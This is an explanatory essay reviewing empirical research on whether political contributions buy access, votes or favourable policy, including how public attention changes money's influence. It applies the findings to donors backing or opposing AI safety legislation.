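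Early money has better uses than advertising. It can pay for experiments that show which voters to approach and which advertisements to run, and the results are most useful while most of the budget is unspent. It can also pay for staff and help a little-known candidate look serious to other donors. Bird and Peress found some support for the idea that visibility leads to more visibility. In presidential primaries, low-polling candidates typically gained support even when rivals attacked them, apparently because the attacks made them look like contenders. There is less room for this in a two-candidate House primary, because a vote that one candidate loses generally goes to the other.

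Part of the apparent advantage of giving early may come from being able to influence primaries. Congressional primaries run from March to September, so a donor who gives in winter can affect both the primary and the general election, while one who gives in October can affect only the general election. In a safe district, the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress, so the useful deadline for giving is the primary date. A donor there who gives a month before a June primary may have more effect on who wins than one who pays for general-election advertising in the same month.

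## What do contributions get from politicians already in office?

Most members of Congress keep their seats whatever donors do, so a donor who wants a law soon has to deal mainly with people already in office. Politicians often vote the way their donors would like, but this would happen even if money changed nothing, because people give to politicians they agree with. Comparing votes can also hide a real effect: if a donor gives only to wavering legislators and wins some of them over, the group will still vote the donor's way less often than firm allies who received nothing. Researchers therefore look for cases in which something other than a donor's judgement decided who got money, or who knew about it.

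### Getting a meeting

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. These were all the members of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill (formally signed on as supporters). In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given to political campaigns agreed to attend.

Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* describes how CREDO turned these requests into an experiment. It sorted the offices into sets of three with similar voting records, seniority and districts, then picked one office from each set at random. The email to that office described the visitors as "local campaign donors", while the emails to the other two described them as "local constituents". The emails were otherwise identical. CREDO didn't tell any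 office who the donors were, how much they had given or which candidates they had supported.

| Who met the group | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) | Probability of so large a gap if the label had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 7% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| The member or any senior aide | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
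| Any of those, a legislative assistant or the district director | 30.7% | 37.5% | 17% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 26% |

Donors were only slightly more likely than constituents to get a meeting, but much more likely to meet someone senior. Of the 64 offices asked to meet donors, eight offered the member or the chief of staff, compared with three of the 127 asked to meet constituents. We can be fairly confident that being described as donors helped, but with so few senior meetings, we can't tell whether it made one twice as likely or eight times as likely.

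The experiment can't show why mentioning donors helped. Offices might have hoped for a contribution, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the bill. Staff might also have taken the mention as a sign that CREDO was serious. If offices are hoping for money, a safety donor may have to keep giving. If they are looking for signs of knowledge and commitment, a well-prepared expert might get the same meeting without giving anything.

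The experiment also does not measure the value of a larger gift, because it compared donors with non-donors and mentioned no amounts. Kalla and Broockman argue that someone who hands a politician a generous cheque is unlikely to get less attention than an unnamed group of donors. That is plausible, but the extra access gained by giving more could fall quickly after the first gift. A donor who can already reach the chief of staff, for example, may gain little by giving twice as much. No one has run an experiment that tests this.

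The offices were also probably sympathetic. CREDO's email offered to explain why the legislator's "base" wanted the bill, which suggests it was writing to Democrats. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices* (Liu 2022) found a similar limit in the records of lobbyists for foreign clients, who must tell the Justice Department which officials they contact and which campaigns they give to. Between 1998 and 2019, these lobbyists asked for meetings almost exclusively with legislators they had given to. Donors got meetings more often than non-donors, but only with legislators of their own party who had similar views. Liu warns that we can't tell from the records whether the money caused the meetings. If AI policy works the same way, safety campaigns will need Republican donors to get meetings with Republicans.

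In an experiment reported in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez (2020) sent public records requests to cities in five states and found no evidence that officials treated political donors better than other engaged citizens. Citing the freedom of information law did help, and brought faster first replies. The result is evidence against the idea that officials everywhere favour donors, but it is weak evidence about Congress, because the law requires cities to answer records requests, whereas members of Congress can refuse any meeting and have little time for them. Liu cites a congressional commission's finding from the late 1970s that the average representative spent 1.1% of the working week meeting interest groups.

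### Work inside Congress

A legislator who already agrees with a donor can do much more for a bill than vote for it, such as writing amendments, negotiating with colleagues and pressing a committee chair to bring it forward. Hall and Wayman (1990), in *Buying Time*, argued that researchers had found little effect of money because they were studying votes by the whole chamber. Hall and Wayman expected the effects to appear more in committees, and in how much legislators did rather than how they voted. If they are right, a donor can get something valuable from an ally without changing the ally's mind. AI rules are technical, and a committed legislator on the right committee could have a lot of influence over what a test must cover or which companies must run it.

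Business donors behave as if committee seats matter. When a party loses many seats in an election, it also loses places on committees, and some of its members have to leave committees they wanted to stay on. Powell and Grimmer (2016), in *Money in Exile*, call this "committee exile". They found that industries regulated by a committee cut their donations to members who had been forced off it, which suggests that the industries had been paying for short-term access. The legislators' personal beliefs presumably had not changed, so the cuts are better explained by a wish for influence than by simple agreement. But this shows only what donors hope to get for their money, and they may not get it.

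Individual executives follow the same pattern, though influence is a smaller part of their motive. In *What Drives U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior?*, Teso tracked contributions by 263,668 corporate leaders. They became much more likely to give to a member of Congress when that member gained power over policies affecting their company. Yet Teso estimates that the wish for influence explains only 16% of the gap between what they gave to such members and to others.

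Money can also change which legislators have power. Powell's *Money and Internal Influence in Congress* found that members who raise money for their colleagues are more likely to become party or committee leaders, and more easily win their colleagues' votes for their own bills. A donor could therefore advance AI safety by helping a legislator committed to it become a successful fundraiser, even if the money changed nobody's opinion about AI. A study that measured only whether recipients voted differently would miss this effect.

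Relying on a few large donors may, however, make politicians less active in office. In *Campaign contributions and legislative behavior*, a study from the London School of Economics, Parmigiani (2025) found that members of Congress whose donations were more concentrated among a few donors sponsored fewer bills, gave fewer floor speeches and testified less often before committees. For bills, the link was stronger on subjects related to redistribution, such as health and social welfare. Parmigiani suggests that these members may be doing favours for their top donors, trying to keep them, or relaxing because their funding is secure.

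The link is a correlation, so causation could run the other way. Legislators who do little in public may attract few small donors and so depend on a few large ones. But if Parmigiani is right about which causes which, a wealthy safety donor who becomes one legislator's main funder could end up with a loyal ally who does less, and the same money might work better if it came from many donors.

### Votes, and the puzzle of the missing money

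In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns that year cost about $200 million, while government decisions affected hundreds of billions of dollars. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) showed that the gap was still huge in 2000, when defence firms and their employees gave $13.2 million and the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts.

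Companies contribute much less than they would if contributions bought such decisions, which would make them among the best investments available. 40% of the 500 largest American companies did not have a political action committee (PAC), a fund through which a company's managers can jointly give limited sums to candidates. Only 4% of PAC contributions were at or near the legal limit.

Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most political giving is a form of consumption, like giving to charity or public radio. People give because they care about politics, enjoy taking part or have friends who ask them to. About 21 million Americans gave in 2000, and the average gift was roughly $115, too little for anyone to expect a favour in return. Even the 94 top executives in the study gave only about 0.05% of their pay, close to the share of national income that went to campaigns.

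This explains why ordinary donors give, but it may not explain why people give $25 million each to an AI super PAC. In 2000, PACs spent only about $20 million on campaigning independently of candidates.

The same researchers surveyed nearly 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to push votes away from what donors wanted. The researchers then analyzed how often House members voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, between 1978 and 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a rise of at most 2 points on a 100-point scale, while a change in the representative's party made a difference of more than 30 points. When they compared each legislator only with the same legislator in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

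Other researchers disputed this conclusion. *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian, 2023) cites two 2005 reviews that found evidence that money and votes were related, one by Thomas Stratmann and the other by Douglas Roscoe and Shannon Jenkins.

The 2003 tally gives some support to the critics. If money and votes were unrelated, chance would produce a significant result in the expected direction in about one of every 40 estimates, but the tally found one in about every four. Some relationship must therefore exist in the published studies, though it could arise because donors choose friendly legislators or because journals prefer striking results.

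### The sugar votes

American sugar growers benefit from import quotas and price supports that cost consumers $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year. An amendment to cut this help failed in the House by 221 votes to 206 in 2013, and a similar one failed by 278 to 137 in 2018. Between the two votes, the industry increased its contributions to House members by more than half, after inflation.

Grier and colleagues studied the 93 districts whose representative voted differently the second time. Like Levitt's comparison of rematches, this removes the effect of anything that stayed the same, such as a sugar mill that employs many voters. They estimated that representatives in these districts had about a 75% chance of supporting the amendment if they received nothing from the industry, and that $15,500 reduced that to around 20%. They still found an effect when they looked only at the 53 representatives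 who had cast both votes and switched sides. Contributions rose by 67% for the 47 of them who moved towards the industry and fell by 80% for the six who moved away.

The researchers call the effect causal, but industry lobbyists might have persuaded legislators with arguments, and the industry might then have rewarded those legislators with money. The main analysis counts contributions through the end of the year of each vote, so some came after the vote. The effect remained when the researchers counted only money given before the vote, but donors can also anticipate that a legislator will change position. The figures also apply to districts that switched, where representatives were probably easier to influence than elsewhere.

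Grier and colleagues think they found an effect where many others did not because of the issue they studied. Studies of a narrow issue with an obvious financial interest tend to find more than studies of broad measures, such as business donations and overall support for business, which tend to find little once they account for each legislator's usual position. In the sugar case, the cost to each consumer was about $10 a year, so few voters had a reason to pay attention, and hardly anyone funded the other side. The three largest American candy companies, which would gain from cheaper sugar, gave House members $152,900 in 2018, compared with the sugar industry's $5.2 million.

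Close votes on other bills offer a different kind of evidence. Donors buying votes should buy just enough to win, which should produce more narrow victories than narrow defeats, with contributions arriving around the time of those victories. *Vote Buying in the US Congress* (Matter, Roberti and Slotwinski, 2019) found a link between narrowly passed bills and contributions made around the time of the vote in two decades of House votes. But party leaders also avoid holding votes they expect to lose, which would produce narrow victories even without vote buying. This explains the timing of the contributions less well, though hard-fought bills may simply attract more donations.

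### Do companies profit from the politicians they support?

Researchers can also study whether donors end up better off, rather than how politicians vote. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch did this with nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies, according to their summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. They looked at very close races in which a company had given to only one candidate. Luck largely decides such races, so companies that backed narrow winners should otherwise resemble those that backed narrow losers. If politicians reward their donors, the share prices of companies that backed winners should rise after the election.

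When a company's candidate won, the company's value rose by an average of 0.05%, which could easily be chance, according to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017). The researchers could rule out an average effect above 0.3%. They also found no clear effect in Senate races alone, in races for governor, or in elections after the 2010 *Citizens United* ruling.

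A 0.3% effect would still be very large compared with what the companies paid. The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle, spread over several candidates. An extra 0.3% would be worth $3 million, or 800 times what the company gave. Even the 0.05% estimate, if it were real, would be worth about $500,000. The result therefore rules out a large change in a company's value from one more friendly politician, but contributions could still be an excellent small investment.

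The method also leaves out some of the politicians a company would most want to influence. Powerful committee chairs usually win re-election easily, so they rarely appear in a sample of close races. A second test partly addressed this by following 119 Senate races on a betting market and checking whether a company's shares moved when its candidate's chances of winning changed. It also found no significant effect, but safe chairs are hard to study this way too, because their chances hardly change.

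Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, found a much larger effect using close special elections, which fill seats that become vacant between regular elections. Companies that had supported the winner did better than those that had supported the loser by 1.7% to 6.8% of their value. Special elections make the effect easier to isolate because no other races are moving the market on the same day. But they are rare, and in a small sample a few lucky or unlucky companies can distort the average. The larger study is better evidence about the typical contribution, though it doesn't rule out big gains in unusual cases.

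Changes in the law are another test, since they affect all donors at once. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda (2004), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions*, looked at the share prices of large companies when Congress, regulators or the courts unexpectedly made it easier or harder for them to give. One of these changes ended about $300 million in corporate gifts to parties. The changes had no apparent effect on the donors' share prices.

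Fouirnaies and Fowler (2021), in *Do campaign contributions buy favorable policies?*, applied the same idea to insurance, which state governments regulate closely. They compared the industry's fortunes within each state before and after changes in contribution rules, and found little evidence that being able to give helped insurers. They found only suggestive evidence of a benefit in states where voters elect the insurance commissioner. A benefit there would make sense, because an elected commissioner needs campaign money and has direct power over the industry.

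The rule change most relevant to super PACs was *Citizens United*, which overturned bans on independent corporate election spending in 23 states. *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy* (Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson, 2022) compared tax policy in states that lost a ban with policy in states that never had one. It found no significant effect on tax rates, tax revenue or special tax breaks for individual companies over the following decade. Other researchers had already shown that independent spending rose more in the states that lost their bans, so the result does not simply reflect companies ignoring the ruling.

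For most tax rates, however, the study could rule out only changes larger than 10% to 20%. An earlier study by Martin Gilens and colleagues estimated that the ruling cut state corporate tax rates by about 4%. Slattery and colleagues argue that their method is more reliable, but it can't rule out a 4% cut. They also point out that the old bans may not have limited corporate influence much, in which case removing them would change little even if money mattered a great deal.

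### How a donor can gain access but leave no trace in policy

For a contribution to change policy through access, the money has to buy access, the access has to change what a politician does, and the politician's actions have to change policy. Public Affairs Council's *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo*, from an association with an interest in defending PACs, quotes Fowler and his colleagues on this sequence. Each step can work some of the time and still leave an overall effect too small for researchers to detect.

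The CREDO experiment shows how much smaller the effect on cosponsorship could be than the effect on access. Describing the visitors as donors raised the chance of meeting the member or a senior aide by about 13 percentage points. If one in ten of these extra meetings persuaded a legislator to cosponsor the bill, the label would raise cosponsorship by 1.3 points, or two or three legislators if used with all 191 offices. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the experiment, with the same share in both groups. With so few cosponsors, chance could easily produce a gap of several points in either direction, which would hide a 1.3-point effect. Repeating the experiment with all 435 House members would not solve this problem.

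Access may also affect outcomes that researchers rarely measure. A meeting could lead to a changed definition or an added exemption in a bill, which a study of votes or tax rates would miss. Opponents may get meetings too, and the two sides' access could cancel out, as rival advertising can.

Donors may influence parties as well as individual politicians. *Either with Us or Against Us* argues that studies of individual recipients miss this, because Democrats and Republicans now vote as two solid blocs and use campaign money mainly to win control of Congress. If a company's gift affects a party's position, the party's legislators will change their votes whether or not they received money from the company, so comparing recipients with non-recipients would show no difference.

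### From sugar growers to safety donors

The access experiment may apply best to safety-motivated giving. CREDO's members wanted a chemical banned and had no obvious financial stake in the ban. Offices still gave them meetings with more senior people, so donors do not need to represent an industry to benefit. Safety donors may have an advantage if legislators place more trust in people who don't stand to profit, though an AI company such as Anthropic would find it harder to earn that trust.

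The share-price studies apply less well to AI safety donations. A rule that requires companies to test AI models for dangerous abilities would not make most of its supporters richer, and it could reduce the value of the companies it covers. Changes in share prices would therefore be a poor measure of whether the donors who wanted the rule had succeeded.

These donors also judge the result differently. Fowler and his colleagues note in their summary for the Cato Institute that any gain to a company is too small to repay an individual executive for giving to its PAC. Someone who gives to reduce the risk of a pandemic counts the benefit to everyone, so even a very small chance of changing a law could be worth the money. But this motive also makes the amount given a poor guide to its effect, because a donor who cares deeply about a cause may keep giving without knowing whether it helps, while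 a company that gets nothing has a reason to stop.

The sugar study offers safety donors the most encouraging evidence about votes. Like sugar policy, the details of an AI testing rule are narrow and technical, and few voters have an opinion about them. But the sugar industry faced almost no opposing money, whereas safety donors face Leading the Future and the lobbying budgets of some of the world's largest companies. They will probably have to pay more than sugar growers did for each legislator they win over.

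Sugar growers also had an easier job because they were defending a programme that already existed. They needed only enough votes in one chamber to defeat an amendment. Safety donors who want a new federal law have to get it through committees, both chambers and the president. Their position is closer to the growers' when they oppose preemption, because the state laws they want to protect stay in force if Congress does nothing.

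## What happens to the influence of money when voters start watching?

Campaign contributions seem to influence politicians most when few voters pay attention. The votes on sugar, an issue that few voters followed, fit this pattern. The pattern might also help explain why studies of tax rates and share prices found so little, because those studies average over issues that voters watched and issues they ignored.

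The most direct tests come from the economists Ulrich Matter and Alois Stutzer. They studied a burst of attention to two copyright bills and later, with Patrick Balles, House votes held while disasters filled the news. Both tests mostly concern opposed money, which pushes politicians away from what voters want. Safety-motivated giving is largely aligned money, which pushes politicians towards what voters already favour, and attention may affect it differently.

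### A politician's calculation

Matter and Stutzer (2016), in *Does Public Attention Reduce the Influence of Interest Groups?*, assume that politicians mainly want to win re-election. A politician can back a bill, back the existing law, declare neutrality or say nothing, and chooses whichever brings the most electoral support. The support from taking a public position is

*S* = *β*Δ*c* + *ρ*Δ*v* − *o*

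where

- *S* is the net electoral support the politician expects from the position, compared with saying nothing;
- Δ*c* is the extra money the position would bring from groups that like it, minus the money it would cost from groups that don't;
- *β* converts money into electoral support, for example through the votes that advertising wins;
- Δ*v* is the number of votes the position would gain, minus the number it would lose, if every voter knew about the issue;
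- *ρ* is the probability that a voter is aware of the issue, from 0 to 1;
- *o* is the cost of speaking, mainly time that the politician could have spent winning votes on something else.

Suppose a politician is deciding whether to back an unpopular bill. In this invented example, backing it would bring contributions worth 300 votes but lose 2,000 votes if every voter knew about the bill, and speaking up would take time worth 100 votes. If no voters know about the bill, the politician gains a net 200 votes by backing it. If one in ten knows, the gain is zero. If half know, the politician would lose a net 800 votes by backing it, and so will stay silent or oppose it.

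The contributions are worth 300 votes in all three cases. In this model, voters' attention adds a second consideration that can outweigh the contributions, without making them less useful. When donors and voters want the same thing, this consideration favours the donors.

### The internet blackout of 2012

In 2011 members of Congress introduced two similar bills against online piracy, the Protect IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate and the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House. The film and music industries wanted them. Internet companies opposed them, partly because the bills would have let the authorities force websites to shut down. Few people had heard of either bill.

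That changed on 18 January 2012, when Wikipedia blacked out its English-language site and Google posted a protest on its home page. According to Sifry's *Jan 18, 2012* (2022), more than 115,000 websites took part, and an estimated ten to fifteen million people told Congress they objected. Sponsors of the bills began to change sides, and Congress dropped both two days later.

Matter and Stutzer collected 598 public statements about the bills and recorded the last position each of 534 members of Congress took before the blackout and after it.

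| Last recorded position | Before the blackout | After the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of the bills | 69 | 3 |
| Against the bills | 48 | 205 |
| Undecided | 30 | 43 |
| No public statement | 387 | 283 |

They then compared these positions with the money each member had received in the year before the blackout. Before the blackout, a member who had received about $30,000 more from the copyright industry than from the technology industry was about 6 percentage points more likely to support the bills publicly. This estimate controls for party, age, sex, chamber and years in Congress. After the blackout, the link almost disappeared. In the logit version of the analysis, before the blackout the same $30,000 difference roughly doubled the odds that a member would speak in favour rather than say nothing. Afterwards, it raised them by only about 10%. The journal version, *Does Public Attention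 Reduce the Influence of Moneyed Interests?* (Matter and Stutzer, 2019), reports the same pattern.

This study's main strength is that it follows the same people on the same issue. Comparing a famous bill with an obscure one is harder to interpret, because the two may differ in many ways besides fame. Like most studies of contributions, this one can't rule out that donors chose members who already agreed with them. And because only three members were still in favour at the end, Matter and Stutzer could not measure precisely what still predicted support.

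Besides drawing attention, the operators of the sites in the blackout told millions of people which side to take, and some of those operators were companies with a financial interest in the result. The copyright industry's contributions were no longer linked to members' positions, but businesses still influenced the debate, and Google's appeal to the public worked better than contributions.

### Votes held while the news is elsewhere

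*Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2024) uses mass shootings, terrorist attacks, natural disasters and accidents to separate attention from persuasion. These events distracted the public from Congress but were unrelated to the bills before it. For example, a gunman killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, on 17 June 2015. The next day, while reporters were busy with the shooting, the House voted to repeal a tax on medical devices. The study confirmed that local newspapers and television carried less national politics around the days of such events. It covered 666 House votes from 2005 to 2018, of which 63 fell on days of peak distraction.

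They also needed to know what voters in each district wanted. No pollster asks every district about every bill, so they used records of campaign donors, who are politically active. Someone who works for a wind-power company, for example, counted as a supporter of any bill that the alternative energy industry backed. If more than 62.5% of a district's donors with a stake in a bill were on one side, they treated that as the district's position. Donors are richer than other voters, but the measure agreed well with surveys and with the results of California ballot measures.

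Representatives voted with their district about 74% of the time. On ordinary days, an extra $11,000 from groups that opposed the district's position was associated with an 8.3-point rise in the chance that the representative would vote against the district. On days of peak distraction, the rise was 20.8 points. The researchers repeated the comparison 1,000 times with other, randomly chosen days treated as the distracted ones, and never found so large a difference.

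A draft of the same paper, Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2018), covered 490 votes and measured money differently. When donors and voters disagreed, an extra $42,000 made a representative 5.6 percentage points more likely to vote with the donors on ordinary days and 10.9 points more likely after a distracting event. The two versions give very different effects per dollar, but in both, distraction roughly doubles or more than doubles the effect of money from donors who disagree with voters.

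That doubling depends partly on a few very large contributions. When Balles and colleagues capped the largest ones, distraction increased the effect of opposed money by only about a third. The link between money and votes also shrank when they analysed the parties separately, from 8.3 points to 2.4 for Democrats and 3.1 for Republicans. Much of the original figure may therefore reflect industries giving to the party that already agrees with them. Distraction clearly strengthened the link among Democrats, but the increase among Republicans was small enough to be due to chance.

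Another result fits the theory poorly. Representatives who were about to retire responded to distraction about as strongly as those who planned to run again, although they did not face re-election. The researchers suggest that retiring members may still care what people at home think of them, or may be helping their party. Party leaders may also choose when to hold votes on which donors and districts disagree. When the parties split control of the government, votes held on the days when voters were most distracted involved about nine more majority-party members whose donors wanted the bill and whose districts did not.

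The study is good evidence that opposed money has more influence when voters are distracted, but weaker evidence about how much more. It covers a distraction of a few days, whereas public attention to AI could grow over years. It also counts contributions to candidates from political action committees, not the independent super PAC spending that dominates the fight over AI.

### Quiet politics

The behaviour that money influences may also depend on how visible an issue is. *PACs, issue context, and congressional decisionmaking* (Witko, 2006) examined members' votes and their participation in committee work on 20 legislative proposals. Contributions from political action committees influenced votes on issues that were neither visible nor ideological, but were more likely to influence participation on visible, ideological issues.

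This makes sense if voters check only part of what a politician does. A representative may not dare to vote against the district on a famous bill, but few people will notice how many hours the representative spends on amendments. Hall and Wayman expected money to buy this kind of effort. The result suggests that safety donors' contributions could still help after votes on AI become too visible for money to change. However, twenty proposals are a small sample, and a member who cares about an issue tends both to attract donors and to do the work.

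The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls business influence over issues that voters ignore "quiet politics". *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) compares the politics of company takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan with the politics of executive pay, which drew much more public attention. Organised managers largely got the takeover rules they wanted. Culpepper attributes this to their lobbying capacity and legislators' deference to their expertise, and thinks campaign donations were not the real source of their influence.

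These advantages fade when the public becomes interested. *Quiet politics* (2011), an essay on the book, gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest, which few people found interesting until the energy company Enron collapsed. Politicians then had a reason to take up the issue, and the public demanded solutions that business leaders might not like. Business journalists also had a reason to learn the technical details, and managers' expertise became less of an advantage once other people had some too.

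Research on the European Union, where campaign donations matter much less than in Washington, suggests the same. *When and why does business lose* describes the positions of more than a thousand companies, associations and other groups on 70 proposed laws. Business was less successful overall than citizen groups, but could protect its interests when there was little conflict between groups. Little conflict often goes together with little public attention, though the two are not quite the same.

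Companies know that attention can hurt them. *Corporate political strategies for widely salient issues* (Bonardi and Keim, 2005) discusses how firms can stop an issue from becoming prominent and what they can do if that fails. An issue's prominence therefore depends partly on the contest between the two sides. Culpepper's theory suggests that AI companies would do best if the public found AI regulation boring. Companies would find it hard to keep people bored by a technology that many use every day, but easier to keep them bored by a particular reporting threshold. Ten years after the book, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) concluded that quiet politics was still thriving, even though populist movements had made politics in general much noisier.

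### When the money and the voters agree

All this is mostly bad for donors who want something unpopular. On the broad question of whether to regulate AI, that means Leading the Future more than safety donors, since most Americans tell pollsters they want more regulation. If public attention weakens the influence of the industry's money, spending to counter that money becomes less valuable, but we can't infer from this whether attention also weakens the influence of the money safety donors spend on persuading legislators.

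Matter and Stutzer's model can be used to work out an answer, though they don't do so themselves, and what follows is an inference rather than a finding. They turn *S* into a probability by adding a random term for everything they can't observe about a politician. If there are only two options, supporting a rule or not, this gives the standard logit formula:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−*S*)

Here *p* is the probability of support, and an *S* of zero means an even chance. The effect of a little more money on that probability is *β* × *p* × (1 − *p*). The effect is largest when *p* is one half and shrinks towards zero as the politician becomes certain either way.

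A hypothetical legislator is deciding whether to sponsor a rule on testing AI models. Voters would like the rule if they knew about it, so Δ*v* is 6. Sponsoring it takes a lot of time, so *o* is 3. A $10,000 gift raises *S* by 0.2.

| Voters aware of the issue (*ρ*) | *S* before the gift | Probability of support | Marginal effect of money | Increase from a $10,000 gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 5% | 0.045*β* | 1.0 point |
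| Half | 0 | 50% | 0.25*β* | 5.0 points |
| All | 3 | 95% | 0.045*β* | 0.8 points |

A $10,000 gift achieves about five times as much when half the voters are aware as when none are. When no voters are paying attention, the legislator has so little reason to act that the gift rarely changes the decision, and when all of them are, the legislator will almost certainly act without it. The value of aligned money could therefore rise and then fall as attention grows.

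Legislators start with different positions, so rising voter attention can make money more useful with some and less useful with others. A donor could keep getting good results for some time by shifting money from legislators whom voters have already persuaded to those who have only begun to waver. The value of each gift would fall sooner if the donor kept funding the same allies.

The formula applies equally to the industry's money, so if $10,000 from safety donors could easily tip a legislator, the same amount from the industry could easily tip them back. If the model is right, safety donors and the industry will have the same best opportunities, and counter-spending is likely to be heaviest there.

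### Does aligned money really become more valuable?

The model assumes that *β* stays the same as attention rises, which we can check against the copyright bills. The technology industry's contributions were aligned money in that fight, because they favoured the side the public took once it was paying attention. The share of members publicly against the bills rose from 9% before the blackout to 38% afterwards, which is much closer to the middle of the curve. If *β* stayed constant, each dollar from the technology industry should have had nearly three times as much effect on a member's chance of speaking against the bills as it had before.

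Before the blackout, an advantage of about $30,000 in technology money over copyright money more than tripled the odds that a member would speak against the bills rather than say nothing. After the blackout, the same advantage made almost no difference.

Technology companies may have mattered early because they explained the problem to the members they knew, an advantage that ended when everyone heard about it. If so, aligned money buys early supporters but becomes less useful once the public gets involved. But Matter and Stutzer measured the difference between the two industries' contributions, so they could not isolate the effect of technology money. After the blackout, 21 members who had supported the bills changed sides. Members with a lot of copyright money had a special reason to speak against the bills, since doing so distanced them from an unpopular cause. Their statements would have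 weakened the measured link between contributions and positions even if technology money was still helping.

The study of distracting events measured aligned money more directly. In the 2024 version, Balles and colleagues found that an extra $10,000 from groups that agreed with the district was associated with the representative being about 1.6 percentage points more likely to vote with the district. The same amount from groups that disagreed with the district was associated with the representative being 7.4 points less likely to do so. Distraction did not significantly change the effect of aligned money, but the estimate was so imprecise that distraction could have halved or doubled the effect.

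The 2018 draft gives a more precise answer. When donors and voters did not conflict, an extra $42,000 was associated with a 2.6-percentage-point rise in a legislator's chance of voting as the donors wished, and distraction barely changed this. But that group also includes votes on which either donors or voters had no position, so the estimate doesn't isolate the influence of money when the two agreed.

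This stability does not rule out a rise and fall over a longer period. The curve implies a big change in the value of money only if attention greatly changes how likely a politician is to take the popular side. A few days of distraction barely changed that likelihood, since representatives without opposed money voted with their districts about as often as usual. Years of growing attention to AI could move politicians much further along the curve.

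The 2024 results do cast doubt on another part of the model, its use of the same *β* for all money. Aligned money might look weak because the representatives who receive it are already likely to vote with their district. The researchers' logit analysis, which allows for this, narrowed the gap between the two kinds of money, but opposed money still had nearly three times the effect of aligned money. Some of the remaining gap could come from how donors choose whom to support, but the gap is a reason not to read the table's exact figures as a forecast.

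The best direct evidence, from the blackout, suggests that the influence of aligned contributions falls, and the distraction study suggests that it changes little over short periods. Neither shows the rise that the curve makes possible. A rise is most plausible for legislators who would not have considered the issue without public pressure, but researchers have not yet studied them separately.

### Lobbying with the public behind it

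Most lobbying may already be aligned with voters' views. In *Lobbying and Legislative Representation*, Serlin and You (2025) compared the views of voters, legislators and interest groups on the environment, healthcare, immigration and trade. They found that conservative groups were more likely to lobby legislators from conservative districts. If lobbyists mainly paid politicians to defy their voters, one would expect the opposite. The tendency was modest. When a district's voters were one standard deviation further to the right, the groups lobbying its legislator were about 0.1 standard deviations more conservative.

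Lobbying had a small effect on votes, and it moved legislators slightly closer to their districts' views. American groups don't have to report which legislators they lobby, so Serlin and You inferred this from the campaign contributions that each group's lobbyists made. They probably missed some contacts, and a small average effect across four large policy areas doesn't rule out a big effect on a particular bill.

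Two European studies that they summarise also suggest that public support changes the effect of lobbying. In an experiment with elected officials in Denmark and the Netherlands, Rasmussen and Otjes found that public opinion strongly affected how officials intended to vote, while interest groups seemed only to reinforce the views of those already inclined to agree. Giger and Klüver compared votes in the Swiss parliament with referendum results and found that legislators with ties to industry associations and similar groups were more likely to vote against their constituents, while those with ties to cause groups, such as environmental groups, were less likely to.

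Safety donors resemble the Swiss cause groups more than the industry associations, although Anthropic is harder to classify. If the comparison holds, their money should strengthen sympathetic legislators more than it converts hostile ones. That can still be valuable. Serlin and You found that legislators who attracted more lobbying on an issue tended to be more effective at making laws on it, which fits Witko's finding about participation. But the causation may run the other way, since lobbyists have good reason to seek out effective legislators.

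Aligned donors can also tell politicians what voters think. Politicians often misjudge opinion in their own districts. Serlin and You cite an experiment by Butler and Nickerson in which legislators who received local survey results were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. In the model, such results change the politician's estimate of Δ*v*, which contributions cannot do. A good local poll costs far less than a television campaign. Polling is most useful when opinion has changed and politicians haven't noticed, and an industry donor whose position is unpopular wouldn't gain from sharing such polls. The advantage shrinks once politicians have learnt their voters' views from elections or angry phone calls.

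A donor can also pay to increase public attention. In the model, the benefit of raising *ρ* depends on Δ*v*, so raising it helps the side that voters favour and hurts the other. The websites that blacked out their pages did this very successfully, but Matter and Stutzer doubt that many groups could repeat it. Attention is hard to steer, and few campaigners control something as widely read as Wikipedia. Attention can also fade quickly. Sifry notes that organisers never turned the millions who protested in 2012 into a lasting movement of similar size. Spending on attention also has a limit, because it can't raise awareness among voters who already know about the issue.

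### Attention to a bill and attention to its details

Few voters will have an opinion on whether a company should test a model before training ends or only before release. On a clause like that, Δ*v* is close to zero, so the politician's choice depends on money, expertise and the effort of getting involved, even if the bill itself is well known.

Safety money is neither aligned nor opposed on a question like this. Its influence need not fall as attention to AI rises, and could grow if public pressure puts a bill on the agenda that would not otherwise exist. The distraction study can't test this because it covers only final votes on whole bills, not amendments. Balles and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that amendments matter to interest groups, and say that their results would then understate the influence of money.

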